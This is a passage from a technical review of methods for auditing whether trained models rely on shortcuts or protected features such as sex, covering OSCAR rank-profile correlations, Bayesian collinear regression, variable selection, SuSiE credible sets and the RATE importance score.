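2. Divide the images into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions by their average attribution.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the test images. The list of medians is the network's *rank profile*.
4. Correlate the audited network's profile with the feature predictor's, after removing what each shares with the baseline.

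Without the last adjustment, the profiles might agree only because all three networks rely on the middle of the picture. Write T for the audited network's profile, S for the feature predictor's and B for the baseline's. If r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, the adjusted or *partial* correlation is

ρ(T, S | B) = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

If T and S each have a correlation of 0.8 with B and a correlation of 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for B is zero. Each region adds to or subtracts from the total, and a map of these contributions shows where the agreement comes from.

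An earlier version shows why the form of the adjustment matters. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the baseline's profile from the other two and correlated the differences. On brain scans, this gave correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 for sex, but only 0.32 and 0.08 for race. However, subtracting the same profile from two others itself creates a correlation, which would be 0.5 for three unrelated profiles with equal spread. In a permutation test that allowed for this, only two of the four results for sex were significant. OSCAR's formula gives zero for unrelated profiles.

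The OSCAR experiments used photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, the audited networks learned from 10,000 images in which all but 50 followed the same pattern. For example, nearly all blond people were women and nearly all others were men. Of the 1,347 brain scans, 29 broke the pattern. The partial correlations, over several ways of dividing the images, were as follows.

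| Task | Protected feature | ResNet50 network | InceptionV3 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in faces | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain scans | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

Achara and colleagues then added more images that broke the pattern, until these made up 40 per cent of the training set. The partial correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. Encoding hardly changed in some of the same networks. A simple classifier recovered sex from the internal values of the ResNet50 X-ray network with an AUC of 0.924 when the training data were most skewed and 0.909 when they were balanced. OSCAR therefore responds to changes that a test of encoding can miss.

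The size of the correlation is a less clear guide to how much the network relies on the feature. Suppose the audited profile were the baseline's plus a multiple of the feature predictor's, T = B + k·S. Removing B from both T and S leaves two lists that differ only by the factor k, so the partial correlation is 1 whether k is 0.01 or 10. In practice, noise would hide a very small k, but a correlation of 0.96 still doesn't measure how much the output would change if the patient's sex changed.

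Two networks can also use the same region for different purposes. One might use the lower chest to find fluid and the other to find breast tissue. The baseline adjustment should remove some of this overlap, but Achara and colleagues treat the baseline only as an approximate reference because it may contain shortcuts too. The method also depends on the quality of the attribution maps and on how well the images align.

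Achara and colleagues' best evidence that the regions matter is an intervention in which they used the maps to turn down regions associated with the protected feature and turn up regions associated with the task. On faces, this raised ResNet50's accuracy for its worst-served group from 21 to 75 per cent, whereas shuffled maps left it at 21 per cent on average. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26 to 30 per cent for ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. They suggest that signs of sex are more diffuse in X-rays, and that the fluid is not always in the same place.

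### Unequal results without reliance

Accuracy for the worst-served group measures *group disparity*, a difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors. Disparity can accompany reliance, but either can occur without the other. Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from each group, and b is a permitted yes/no input that is more common in the group with a = 1.

| Group | b | Applicants | Rule 1: approve if b = 1 | Rule 2: approve if b = a |
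|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | 60 | approve | approve |
| a = 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse | refuse |
| a = 0 | 1 | 40 | approve | refuse |
| a = 0 | 0 | 60 | refuse | approve |

Rule 1 ignores a, so changing a alone would not alter any decision, yet the rule approves 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. Rule 2 approves 60 people from each group, but changing a would reverse all 200 decisions. Changing a from 0 to 1 turns 100 refusals into approvals and 100 approvals into refusals, so even the finite differences average to zero unless the auditor takes their absolute values first. Scholbeck and colleagues advise against summarising a nonlinear model by one average effect, and recommend separate averages for parts of the data where the effect is similar.

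Something close to Rule 1 happened in an experiment with census data. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year so that its output no longer depended on sex. The old and new models agreed on more than 98 per cent of test cases, and the gap between men and women in predicted high earnings fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. When the researchers divided this gap among the inputs, the share for sex dropped to zero, while the shares for marital status and family relationship rose because the model had replaced sex with these proxies.

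A low score for sex was accurate in that case, but *You shouldn't trust me* (2020) shows that a network can be made to produce a low importance score for a sensitive feature it still uses.

### Requirements for a better measure

To detect a jump, a measure has to compare outputs at values that the feature can actually take. Computing a posterior for the gradient does not get around this. If every plausible network resembled f, the posterior for the gradient at a = 0 would be narrow and close to 0.0009. This would look like strong evidence that the networks ignore a, even though the posterior for f(1) − f(0) would be just as narrow and close to 1.

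When many inputs each carry some information about the protected feature, the importance measure also has to change or score them together, because the effect of each one alone may be too small to detect. OSCAR does this within regions, but the traces of sex in a chest X-ray may extend across most regions.

Separating a feature from its proxies is harder. A network trained to predict sex or race will use any proxy that helps, so a map of that network mixes the feature with its proxies. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but their weaker predictions of race seemed to come from known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data.

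In tabular data, an auditor can measure direct reliance on the protected feature by changing it while holding its proxies fixed, or include reliance through the proxies by scoring the feature and its proxies as a group. Both are straightforward for a single trained network. Across all the networks that fit the data, direct reliance is hard to determine if the feature and a proxy nearly always agree, as s and c do.

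## Two nearly identical predictors in Bayesian regression

Linear regression is the simplest setting for studying how much a posterior can reveal about two inputs that nearly always agree. With normally distributed noise and a normal prior, an analyst can calculate the posterior exactly, so any uncertainty in the answer comes from the data and the prior, not from an approximation. The small network used earlier, f = a·s + b·c, has this linear form, where s marks the hospital and c measures the opacity of the lungs.

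### A long, thin posterior

Suppose both inputs are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.99 across 100 training cases. The labels come from c alone through y = c + e, where the noise e has variance 1. The analyst gives a and b independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1.

The posterior for a and b is then also normal. Its *precision matrix*, the inverse of its covariance matrix, is the sum of a term from the data and a term from the prior:

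Λ = XᵀX / σ² + I

Here X is the table of inputs with one row per case, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀX has 100 on the diagonal and 99 off it, so

Λ = [[101, 99], [99, 101]]

This matrix has eigenvalue 101 + 99 = 200 in the direction where a and b rise together, and 101 − 99 = 2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. These eigenvalues are precisions, or inverse variances, so the posterior standard deviation is ten times as large in the second direction as in the first. The prior contributes 1 to each eigenvalue, which is 0.5% of the first and half of the second.

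The determinant of Λ is 101² − 99² = 400, and inverting the matrix gives the posterior covariance:

Λ⁻¹ = (1/400) · [[101, −99], [−99, 101]]

Each weight therefore has a standard deviation of √(101/400) ≈ 0.50, and the correlation between them is −99/101 ≈ −0.98. The posterior mean is Λ⁻¹Xᵀy / σ². If the noise happens to be uncorrelated with both inputs in this sample, Xᵀy is (99, 100), and

- mean of a = (101·99 − 99·100) / 400 ≈ 0.25
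- mean of b = (101·100 − 99·99) / 400 ≈ 0.75

| Quantity | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, the weight on s | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.74 to 1.23 |
| b, the weight on c | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.24 to 1.73 |
| a + b | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| b − a | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.46 to 2.46 |

The interval for the sum of a and b excludes zero, but the separate intervals for a and b both include it. The data therefore establish that the pair of inputs matters, but not which of the two does. An analyst who looked only at the separate intervals might wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

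Shen and Broderick (2025), in *Wild posteriors in the wild*, call this shape a needle and give collinear regression as the familiar example. Their two inputs have a correlation of −0.995, so the data determine the difference between the weights instead of the sum.

The long, narrow region where the posterior is concentrated contains very different networks. A network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 relies almost entirely on the shortcut, but its value of b − a is 1.3 standard deviations from the posterior mean. For a network that ignores the shortcut, with a = 0 and b = 1, the distance is 0.5 standard deviations. The posterior excludes a network with a = b = 0.9 because its value of a + b is eight standard deviations above the posterior mean.

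The shortcut's posterior mean is 0.25 even though s has no effect on the labels. This is because the prior pulls the difference between the two weights halfway to zero. If the prior variance were 100 instead of 1, the mean of a would be 0.005 and its standard deviation 0.71. The estimate also depends on the noise, which would give the shortcut a larger posterior mean than the legitimate input in about 24 per cent of datasets generated in this way.

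### More cases or a weaker correlation

For n cases and correlation ρ, the eigenvalues are n(1 + ρ) + 1 and n(1 − ρ) + 1. The table gives the posterior for several combinations of n and ρ, again with noise uncorrelated with the inputs.

| Cases | Correlation | Mean of a | Standard deviation of a | Standard deviation of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
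| 100 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

A hundred cases at a correlation of 0.9 constrain a about as well as a thousand at 0.99, because n(1 − ρ) is 10 in both. Reducing the standard deviation of a to 0.1 takes roughly 4,900 cases at a correlation of 0.99 and 49,000 at 0.999. In the last row, where the inputs are identical, the even split comes entirely from the prior.

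The pair's importance is easy to detect here because the effect lies along the sum. If the labels came from c − s instead, 100 cases would not clearly show that either input mattered, because at a correlation of 0.99, c − s has a variance of only 0.02, against a noise variance of 1.

Real effects can disappear in this way even at moderate correlations. *Bayesian Variable Selection in Multivariate Regression Under Collinearity in the Design Matrix* (Ghosh and Li, 2025) reports a simulation with ten inputs and four outcomes. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.7, and the first two had effects of 1.25 and −1 on each outcome. With 40 cases, the posterior means of all eight real effects were within 0.013 of zero. With 200 cases, they were close to the true values. Ghosh and Li attribute the failure to having too little data to estimate the effects and the strong correlations in the noise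 together. When they fitted each outcome separately to the same 40 cases, the estimates were 0.85 to 1.03 for the first input and −0.92 to −1.02 for the second.

### How duplicates share an inclusion probability

The analysis so far gives every input some weight. Bayesian *variable selection* allows weights of exactly zero and puts a posterior on which inputs the model contains. As *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) sets out, each input j has an indicator γⱼ, equal to 1 if the input is in the model and 0 if not. The *posterior inclusion probability* of an input is the total posterior probability of all the models that contain it:

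PIPⱼ = Σ p(γ | D), summed over every γ with γⱼ = 1

With s and c there are four possible models. Suppose that each input has a prior probability of 0.1 of being in the model, and that an included weight has the same normal prior as before. A model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its *marginal likelihood*, the likelihood averaged over the prior for its weights. For the same 100 cases, and for a second dataset in which s and c are identical, this gives:

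| | Correlation 0.99 | Identical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| s only | 0.260 | 0.476 |
| c only | 0.696 | 0.476 |
| Both inputs | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Inclusion probability of s | 0.304 | 0.524 |
| Inclusion probability of c | 0.740 | 0.524 |
| At least one of the two | practically 1 | practically 1 |

When two inputs are identical and the model needs only one of them, each has an inclusion probability of about one half. Three copies would have about 0.37 each, and the probability keeps falling as copies are added. *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026), a paper on large biomedical datasets, attributes low inclusion probabilities among highly correlated inputs to the same effect. A shortcut that appears in many nearly identical columns can therefore look unimportant in every one.

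A common rule is to keep every input with an inclusion probability of at least 0.5, which gives the *median probability model*. With three copies of a predictor, the rule would discard all of them, although the posterior probability that the model includes at least one is nearly 1.

### Marginal and joint probabilities

Ghosh and Ghattas (2015) studied this conflict in *Bayesian Variable Selection Under Collinearity*, using real data, simulations and small worked examples. They found that marginal inclusion probabilities, which score each input separately, can lead to different conclusions from joint ones about whether strongly correlated inputs matter, and that the joint ones were more appropriate. They advise analysts to inspect the correlation matrix routinely and to calculate both marginal and joint inclusion probabilities for correlated inputs.

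They explain that strong collinearity can give the posterior over models several peaks. In the example with s and c, the two peaks are at "s only" and "c only". An algorithm that adds or drops one input at a time has to pass through "both" or "neither" to get from one peak to the other, and these models are much less probable. The inclusion probability of 0.304 for s averages over the two peaks, so it does not show that s and c are substitutes.

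"Joint" can refer to two very different probabilities. *Methods and Tools for Bayesian Variable Selection and Model Averaging* (2016) uses it for the probability that both inputs are in the model, which is 0.044 here. The probability that at least one is in the model is practically 1, which shows that the pair matters. The paper also describes conditional inclusion probabilities, which show directly that the inputs substitute for each other. The probability that s is in the model is only about 0.06 if c is in it, but practically 1 if c is not.

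According to Wang (2018), in *Understanding Multicollinearity in Bayesian Model Averaging with BIC Approximation*, Ghosh and Ghattas compared four priors for the weights and found that some gave markedly better predictions than others under collinearity. They also found that the most probable model could predict better than the median probability model.

Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, examined the prior on the models themselves. If each of k copies has a prior inclusion probability of one half, the prior probability that at least one is in the model is

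1 − 2⁻ᵏ

If each of ten copies independently has a prior inclusion probability of θ = 0.5, the prior probability that the model includes at least one is 0.999. An auditor who recorded the hospital in ten equivalent columns would be almost certain, before seeing any data, that the hospital belonged in the model. To keep the group's prior probability at θ, the auditor can give each of the k copies a prior probability of 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/k), which is about 0.07 in this example. Barbieri and colleagues consider this a fix for exact copies, but find it much less clear how to handle other patterns of correlation.

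They also considered exact copies under a prior scaled to the correlations among the inputs (a "g-prior"). They proved that the probability that at least one copy is in the model then determines whether the best single model for prediction includes the group. In their numerical study of two inputs, with correlations from −0.9 to 0.9, the median probability model was the best predictor in about 85 to 92 per cent of cases.

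### Credible sets that name a group

Geneticists often face this problem when they look for the variants that affect a trait, because neighbouring variants can have correlations above 0.99. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SuSiE (for "sum of single effects"), which reports groups of candidate inputs called *credible sets*. A 95 per cent credible set has at least a 95 per cent posterior probability of containing an input whose weight is not zero.

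Their first example has four inputs, where x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and the two pairs are unrelated. The labels depend on x₁ and x₄. With enough data and a prior that favours few effects, the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} each have a posterior probability of about 0.25, so every input has an inclusion probability of about 0.5. A posterior split evenly between {1, 2} and {3, 4} would give the same inclusion probabilities, but would mean that only one pair mattered. The credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} show that the model needs one input from each pair.

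SuSiE builds these sets from a model in which exactly one input has an effect. Fitting this model requires regressing the labels on each input separately. This gives a probability αⱼ that input j is the one with the effect, and these probabilities add up to 1. To form a credible set, the analyst adds inputs in decreasing order of αⱼ until their total probability reaches 0.95.

For several effects, SuSiE writes the weights as the sum of L such single effects, where L is an upper limit chosen by the analyst, and fits them in turn:

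1. Set all L effects to zero.
2. For the first effect, subtract the expected contributions of all the others from the labels.
3. Fit the one-input model to what remains, and store the probabilities and the expected weights.
4. Do the same for each of the other effects, then repeat the whole cycle until the results stop changing.
5. Form a credible set for each effect, and discard any set in which two inputs have an absolute correlation below 0.5.

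In the example with four inputs, suppose x₁ has the larger effect. The first fit then gives x₁ and x₂ a probability of about 0.5 each, and the second does the same for x₃ and x₄. Older stepwise methods pick one input from each pair arbitrarily and then treat the choice as certain.

Repeating the cycle lets the method correct early mistakes. In one simulation with 1,000 genetic variants, two had real effects, but a third had the strongest association with the trait because it was correlated with both. After one cycle, SuSiE produced a credible set that contained the third variant and neither of the two with real effects. After ten cycles, it had two sets, one of 3 variants and one of 37. Each contained a variant with a real effect, and neither contained the third variant.

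Wang and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 simulated datasets based on the genotypes of 574 people. When there was one real effect, 98 per cent of the credible sets contained a real effect and 99 per cent of the real effects were in a set. When there were five, 90 per cent of the sets contained a real effect, but only 37 per cent of the real effects were in a set. Wang and colleagues stress that an input that is in none of the sets may still have an effect. An auditor should therefore not clear a suspected shortcut just because no set includes it.

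### What the sets assume

SuSiE assumes a linear model with normal noise and few effects. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) extends it to time-to-event data and notes that analysts could adapt it to yes/no outcomes and counts. The fitted probabilities are approximate because SuSiE treats the L effects as independent in the posterior. But it keeps the dependence between inputs within each effect, so identical inputs with equal priors get identical results.

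The fitting procedure can fail when effects cancel. Wang and colleagues constructed a series whose average shifts and soon shifts back. Adding either shift alone makes the fit worse, so the procedure found neither when it started from zero. It kept both shifts and reached a much better fit when it started from the true answer.

Credible sets can also overlap. This happened only once in the thousands of genetic simulations, but *Proteogenomic links to human metabolic diseases* sometimes found overlapping sets in real data. The study tried values of L from 2 to 10 and kept the largest for which no set contained correlated variants.

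The assumption that each effect belongs to a single input matters most in an audit. If s and c are the only inputs and L = 1, the original 100 cases give α = 0.73 for c and 0.27 for s, so the 95 per cent set contains both. With 300 cases, α for c reaches 0.95 and the set contains only c. In the ordinary posterior for those 300 cases, the weight on s still has a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.35. SuSiE gives a firm answer with fewer cases because it excludes mixtures such as a = b = 0.5 in advance.

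That exclusion is correct for the process that generated these labels, which uses only c. But it describes trained networks poorly, because they often spread weight over correlated inputs, as penalised training does with s and c. Training on the same 300 cases could produce a network with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and a credible set containing only c would not show that this network relies on the shortcut.

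## The RATE score on a Bayesian neural network

A neural network does not have one coefficient per input, so an analyst cannot read off a posterior for each coefficient as in linear regression. In *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods*, Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues (2018) proposed a substitute for nonlinear models. They compute a coefficient for each input from the model's outputs, then score the input by how far the posterior for the other coefficients shifts when its own coefficient is zero. They call the score RATE, for "relative centrality".

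Crawford and colleagues worked on genetics and used *Gaussian processes*, which put a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. The next year, Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues extended RATE to neural networks in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (2019) and changed how the coefficients are computed. The change largely removes the score's ability to distinguish a shortcut from a strongly correlated legitimate input.

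### From outputs to scores

The calculation for a network has four steps:

1. Compute a posterior for the network's outputs on the cases in the dataset.
2. Project those outputs onto the inputs to get one coefficient per input, called its *effect size analogue* (its "effect" from here on).
3. For each input, set its effect to zero and measure how far the joint posterior for the other effects moves.
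4. Divide each result by the total over all inputs, so that the scores add up to 1.

In the first step, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues give the hidden layers single-valued weights and put a posterior only on the output layer's weights, a restriction with its own costs. Write H for the activations of the last hidden layer, with one row per case. If the output weights have a normal posterior with mean m and covariance V, and b is the output layer's constant term, the outputs f are also normal:

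f ~ N(Hm + b, HVHᵀ)

For a yes/no task, f is the value that the sigmoid turns into a probability. The approximation treats the output weights as independent, but the outputs for different cases are still correlated because every case passes through the same hidden units.

The second step turns this into a posterior for the effects. Crawford and colleagues regress the model's outputs on the inputs:

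β = X⁺f

Here X is the table of inputs and X⁺ is its *pseudo-inverse*, which gives ordinary least-squares coefficients and still exists when inputs are collinear. For the small network f = a·s + b·c, with shortcut s and legitimate input c, using X⁺ recovers a and b exactly unless s and c are identical. Winn-Nuñez, Griffin and Crawford (2023), in *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression*, point out that an effect size, like a regression coefficient, is not enough on its own to determine importance. The third step therefore also uses the posterior's spread and correlations.

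Flaxman's (2018) slides on the method, *Predictor Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Models with RATE*, compare the inputs to players on a team. Losing the worst player hardly changes how the rest of the team performs, while losing the best one changes it a lot.

Crawford and colleagues select inputs that score above 1/p, the score each of the p inputs would have if all were equally important. Because the scores always average 1/p, at least one input will exceed this threshold unless all the scores are equal, even if no input has a real effect. Crawford and colleagues therefore also measure how uneven the scores are.

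### Regression coefficients or covariances

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues replaced the pseudo-inverse because it is unstable when inputs are highly correlated, and pixels in an image can be perfectly collinear. Penalizing large coefficients would help, but they note that choosing the strength of the penalty is not always easy.

A simple example reproduces the instability. Let s and c each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.999, and suppose a network's output depends only on c, through a linear part with slope 1 and a curved part that has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is uncorrelated with c. With 100 cases, the curved part could easily have a chance correlation of 0.1 with the part of s that c does not predict. The regression would then give s an effect of 1.12 and c an effect of −0.12, although the network does not use s.

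Their replacement takes each input separately and computes its covariance with the output:

βⱼ = cov(xⱼ, f)

In the example, both covariances are 1.00, so the extreme coefficients disappear. But the new effects no longer separate s from c. Suppose that f = c and that s has a correlation of 0.95 with c. The gradient with respect to s and the regression coefficient of s are both zero, which is correct. The covariance gives s an effect of 0.95, even though the network doesn't use this shortcut, and gives c an effect of 1.

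More generally, for f = a·s + b·c with correlation ρ,

cov(s, f) = a + ρb and cov(c, f) = ρa + b

A network that uses only s has effects of 1 for s and 0.95 for c, and the values are swapped for a network that uses only c. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues intended nearly collinear inputs to get similar effects. That is reasonable for finding inputs associated with the output, but an auditor testing what the network relies on gets a false positive for every unused input that correlates closely with one the network uses.

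Flaxman's slides describe the effects of standardised inputs as their correlations with the output. The choice between these correlations and regression coefficients matters only when the inputs are correlated with each other, because otherwise the two agree.

For a yes/no protected feature a, the covariance has a simple meaning. If a share q of the cases have a = 1, then

cov(a, f) = q(1 − q) · (average output when a = 1 − average output when a = 0)

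The covariance therefore detects the jump in the earlier loan model that gradients missed. When half the applicants have each value of a, the covariance is 0.25, the largest value possible for outputs between 0 and 1.

However, the formula measures group disparity, which can differ from reliance. Under Rule 1 in the earlier loan table (approve if b = 1), the groups' approval rates differ by 0.2, so a gets an effect of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 although the rule doesn't use it. Under Rule 2 (approve if b = a), the approval rates are equal, so a gets an effect of zero although every decision depends on it.

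Regression correctly assigns effects of 0 to a and 1 to b under Rule 1. But it too fails under Rule 2, because the inputs matter only in combination and a linear projection gives both an effect of zero. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues claim that two networks have the same covariance effects only if their outputs differ by a constant. Rule 2 is a counterexample because it has the same covariance effects as a rule that approves everyone.

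### How far the other effects shift

The third step uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q. It is the average of log(P/Q) over draws from P, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Here P is the posterior for all the other effects, and Q is that posterior given that effect j is zero.

With a normal posterior, the result depends on two numbers. Let z be effect j's posterior mean divided by its standard deviation. Let R² be the share of effect j's posterior variance that a linear combination of the other effects can predict. (R² describes correlations among the effects in the posterior, and it can differ from the correlations among the inputs.)

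Let t be the combination of the other effects that best predicts effect j, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let R be its correlation with effect j. Setting effect j to zero puts it z standard deviations below its mean, which moves the mean of t to −Rz and reduces the variance of t to 1 − R². Combinations of the other effects that are uncorrelated with t do not change, so t accounts for the whole shift.

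The divergence from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to one with mean m and variance v is ½[(1 + m²)/v − 1 + log v]. Substituting m = −Rz and v = 1 − R² gives

KLDⱼ = ½[(1 + R²z²)/(1 − R²) − 1 + log(1 − R²)]

which simplifies to

KLDⱼ = ½[(1 + z²)R²/(1 − R²) + log(1 − R²)]

In the regression example with 100 cases and a correlation of 0.99, we can use the coefficients themselves as the effects. The shortcut s has z = 0.49, the legitimate input c has z = 1.49, and R² is 0.96 for both. The divergences are 13.6 for s and 37.7 for c, so their RATE scores are 0.265 and 0.735.

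The shortcut's divergence would be 10.6 even if its posterior mean were exactly zero, because fixing one of two strongly correlated effects removes most of the uncertainty about the other. Most of the shortcut's score is therefore not evidence that s matters.

The next table gives the score of s for both kinds of effect. As before, the labels come from c alone, the correlation is 0.99 and the noise is uncorrelated with the inputs.

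| Cases | RATE of s, coefficients as effects | RATE of s, covariances as effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.265 | 0.497 |
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

If RATE uses coefficients, an auditor with enough data can eventually rule out reliance on the shortcut s. If it uses covariances, the score of s approaches ρ²/(1 + ρ²) as the data grows, which is 0.495 at this correlation and 0.474 at a correlation of 0.95. With 100 cases, s scores 0.497 when the other input generated the labels and 0.503 when s did, so an auditor would have to distinguish those two values to know which input generated the labels.

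In practice, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues drop the terms that do not involve the posterior mean and compute only

KLDⱼ ≈ ½z²R²/(1 − R²)

They argue that when a dataset has many inputs, the dropped terms are about equal for all of them. Those terms come to ½[R²/(1 − R²) + log(1 − R²)], which is 0.15 when R² is 0.5 and 10.6 when it is 0.96. They are therefore about equal only if the effects are about equally predictable. In the example with coefficients and 100 cases, dropping the terms leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the score of s from 0.265 to 0.10.

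### A large effect can score zero

If R² is zero, the formula gives zero whatever the value of z. For example, a network might have three inputs, where the first input's effect has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1 and is independent of the other two effects, which both have mean zero and a correlation of 0.71 with each other. RATE gives the first input 0 and the others 0.5 each, although the first is the only one with any sign of an effect.

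Crawford and colleagues themselves write that the divergence is zero if and only if the other effects are independent of effect j, and they interpret a zero as meaning that the input is not a key explanatory variable relative to the others. That interpretation may suit a geneticist looking for variants that act together with others. But an auditor who relied on it could clear a shortcut that dominates the output but is unrelated to the legitimate inputs.

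The posterior mean has no influence on RATE when R² is zero, because it enters the formula only through z², which is multiplied by R²/(1 − R²). Ish-Horowicz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RATE will still identify an input that is associated with the outcome but does not vary together with other inputs, because RATE includes the mean. They contrast it with *mutual information*, which in this setting equals −½log(1 − R²) and ignores the mean.

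Their conclusion can still hold in practice because effects are rarely exactly independent. Inputs that are unrelated in the data can share a hidden unit. For example, if s and c are uncorrelated and a network computes f = w(s + c), both effects equal w, so each predicts the other perfectly.

RATE can also identify the right inputs when they are correlated only by chance. In one of Crawford and colleagues' demonstrations, 2,000 simulated individuals had 25 independently generated genetic variants, three of which affected a trait and together explained 60 per cent of its variation. RATE ranked those three highest. Exact independence would have given every input a divergence of zero and left the scores undefined, but in a linear model of this size, chance correlations alone give an R² of about 0.012. If each real effect explained a fifth of the variation, its z² would be about 1,000 and its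 divergence about 6, compared with about 0.006 for a variant with no effect.

### Sixteen weights for a hundred inputs

The formula also fails at the other extreme, when R² equals 1 and the divergence is infinite. The simulations by Ish-Horowicz and colleagues have this problem. Their datasets have 100 inputs, but the network's last hidden layer has only 16 units, and all the uncertainty is in the weights on those units. Each of the 100 effects is therefore a linear combination of the same 16 random weights, plus a constant. Their covariance matrix has rank 16 at most, so it has no inverse, and in general each effect is an exact linear function of the others.

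The same laboratory's R code for RATE, *R/RATE.R* in its SINATRA package, deals with such matrices by using a pseudo-inverse. It breaks the covariance matrix Ω into independent directions and discards any whose variance is 10⁻¹⁰ or less. It inverts the rest to get Ω⁺ and then solves a least-squares problem for each input. Like the approximate formula, it computes only the term with the posterior mean. If the remaining directions are fewer than the inputs and removing one input does not lose any of them, the algebra reduces to

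KLDⱼ = ½μⱼ²(Ω⁺)ⱼⱼ

where μⱼ is the posterior mean of effect j. The network experiments may have inverted the matrix in some other way.

This version gives finite scores, but duplicating an input lowers its score. If k inputs have identical effects that are independent of all the rest, each scores z²/(2k²), and together they score z²/(2k). Suppose a legitimate feature fills two identical columns, an equally strong shortcut fills ten, and their effects are independent. Each legitimate column gets a RATE of 0.42 and each shortcut column gets 0.017. The threshold 1/p is 0.083, so the rule selects both legitimate columns and none of the ten shortcut columns. Adding copies lowers even the sum of their scores, whereas it does not lower the probability that a model includes at least one copy. An extension called groupRATE scores several inputs together.

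### Tests on simulated data

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues simulated datasets in which 30 of the 100 inputs affected the outcome. All 30 had direct effects, which explained 30 per cent of the variance. Ten of them also interacted with another ten, and these interactions explained a further 30 per cent, with noise making up the rest. For yes/no outcomes, they also flipped 10 per cent of the labels. They trained networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units on 70 per cent of the cases and repeated each setting 25 times.

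They compared RATE with two *mimic models*, a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each mimic learns to reproduce the network's average predictions, and the analyst then uses the mimic's importance scores. The table gives the median AUC for ranking inputs with a real effect above inputs without one.

| Cases | Numerical outcome: RATE | Boosted trees | Random forest | Yes/no outcome: RATE | Boosted trees | Random forest |
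|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 30,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

RATE worked well once the network had enough data, despite the singular matrix. The boosted trees matched or beat it in every setting, though the differences were small compared with the variation between repeats. RATE is more practical because the boosted trees took about a hundred times as long and needed tuning by hand.

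These figures measure how well each method finds the inputs that generated the labels. If a network had relied on an input with no real effect, reporting it would have lowered RATE's score. The settings differed only in the number of cases and the type of outcome, so they don't show what happens as a useless input becomes more strongly correlated with a useful one.

Crawford and colleagues tried this, using regression coefficients as the effects. In their example with 25 variants, they gave the three that affected the trait a correlation of 0.9 with three that did not, and they report the same pattern of scores as before. This is a fairly easy case, because by the arithmetic of the linear example, 2,000 cases at a correlation of 0.9 constrain a coefficient about as well as 20,000 at 0.99. Before analysing real data from a plant, they removed markers with correlations of 0.99 or more, which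 cut the number of markers from 1,028 to 524.

The larger test used real genotypes from 2,938 people at 5,747 positions and simulated a trait that depended on 30 of those positions. When ancestry differences explained 30 per cent of the trait's variation, selecting inputs with a RATE above 1/p found 72 per cent of the 30 positions if half the genetic signal came from interactions, and 78 per cent if none did. The median probability model, with its threshold of 0.5, found 24 and 37 per cent respectively.

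Much of that gap may come from the thresholds. In smaller simulations that Flaxman presented, RATE and inclusion probabilities ranked the inputs about equally well. RATE's AUC was 0.747 without population structure and 0.760 with it, and the AUC for inclusion probabilities was 0.761 and 0.748. But 67 per cent of the real effects passed the RATE threshold, while 10 per cent passed the inclusion probability threshold. The RATE threshold of 1/p is lenient when there are thousands of inputs, and Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce slightly more false positives.

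### Inputs must keep a fixed meaning

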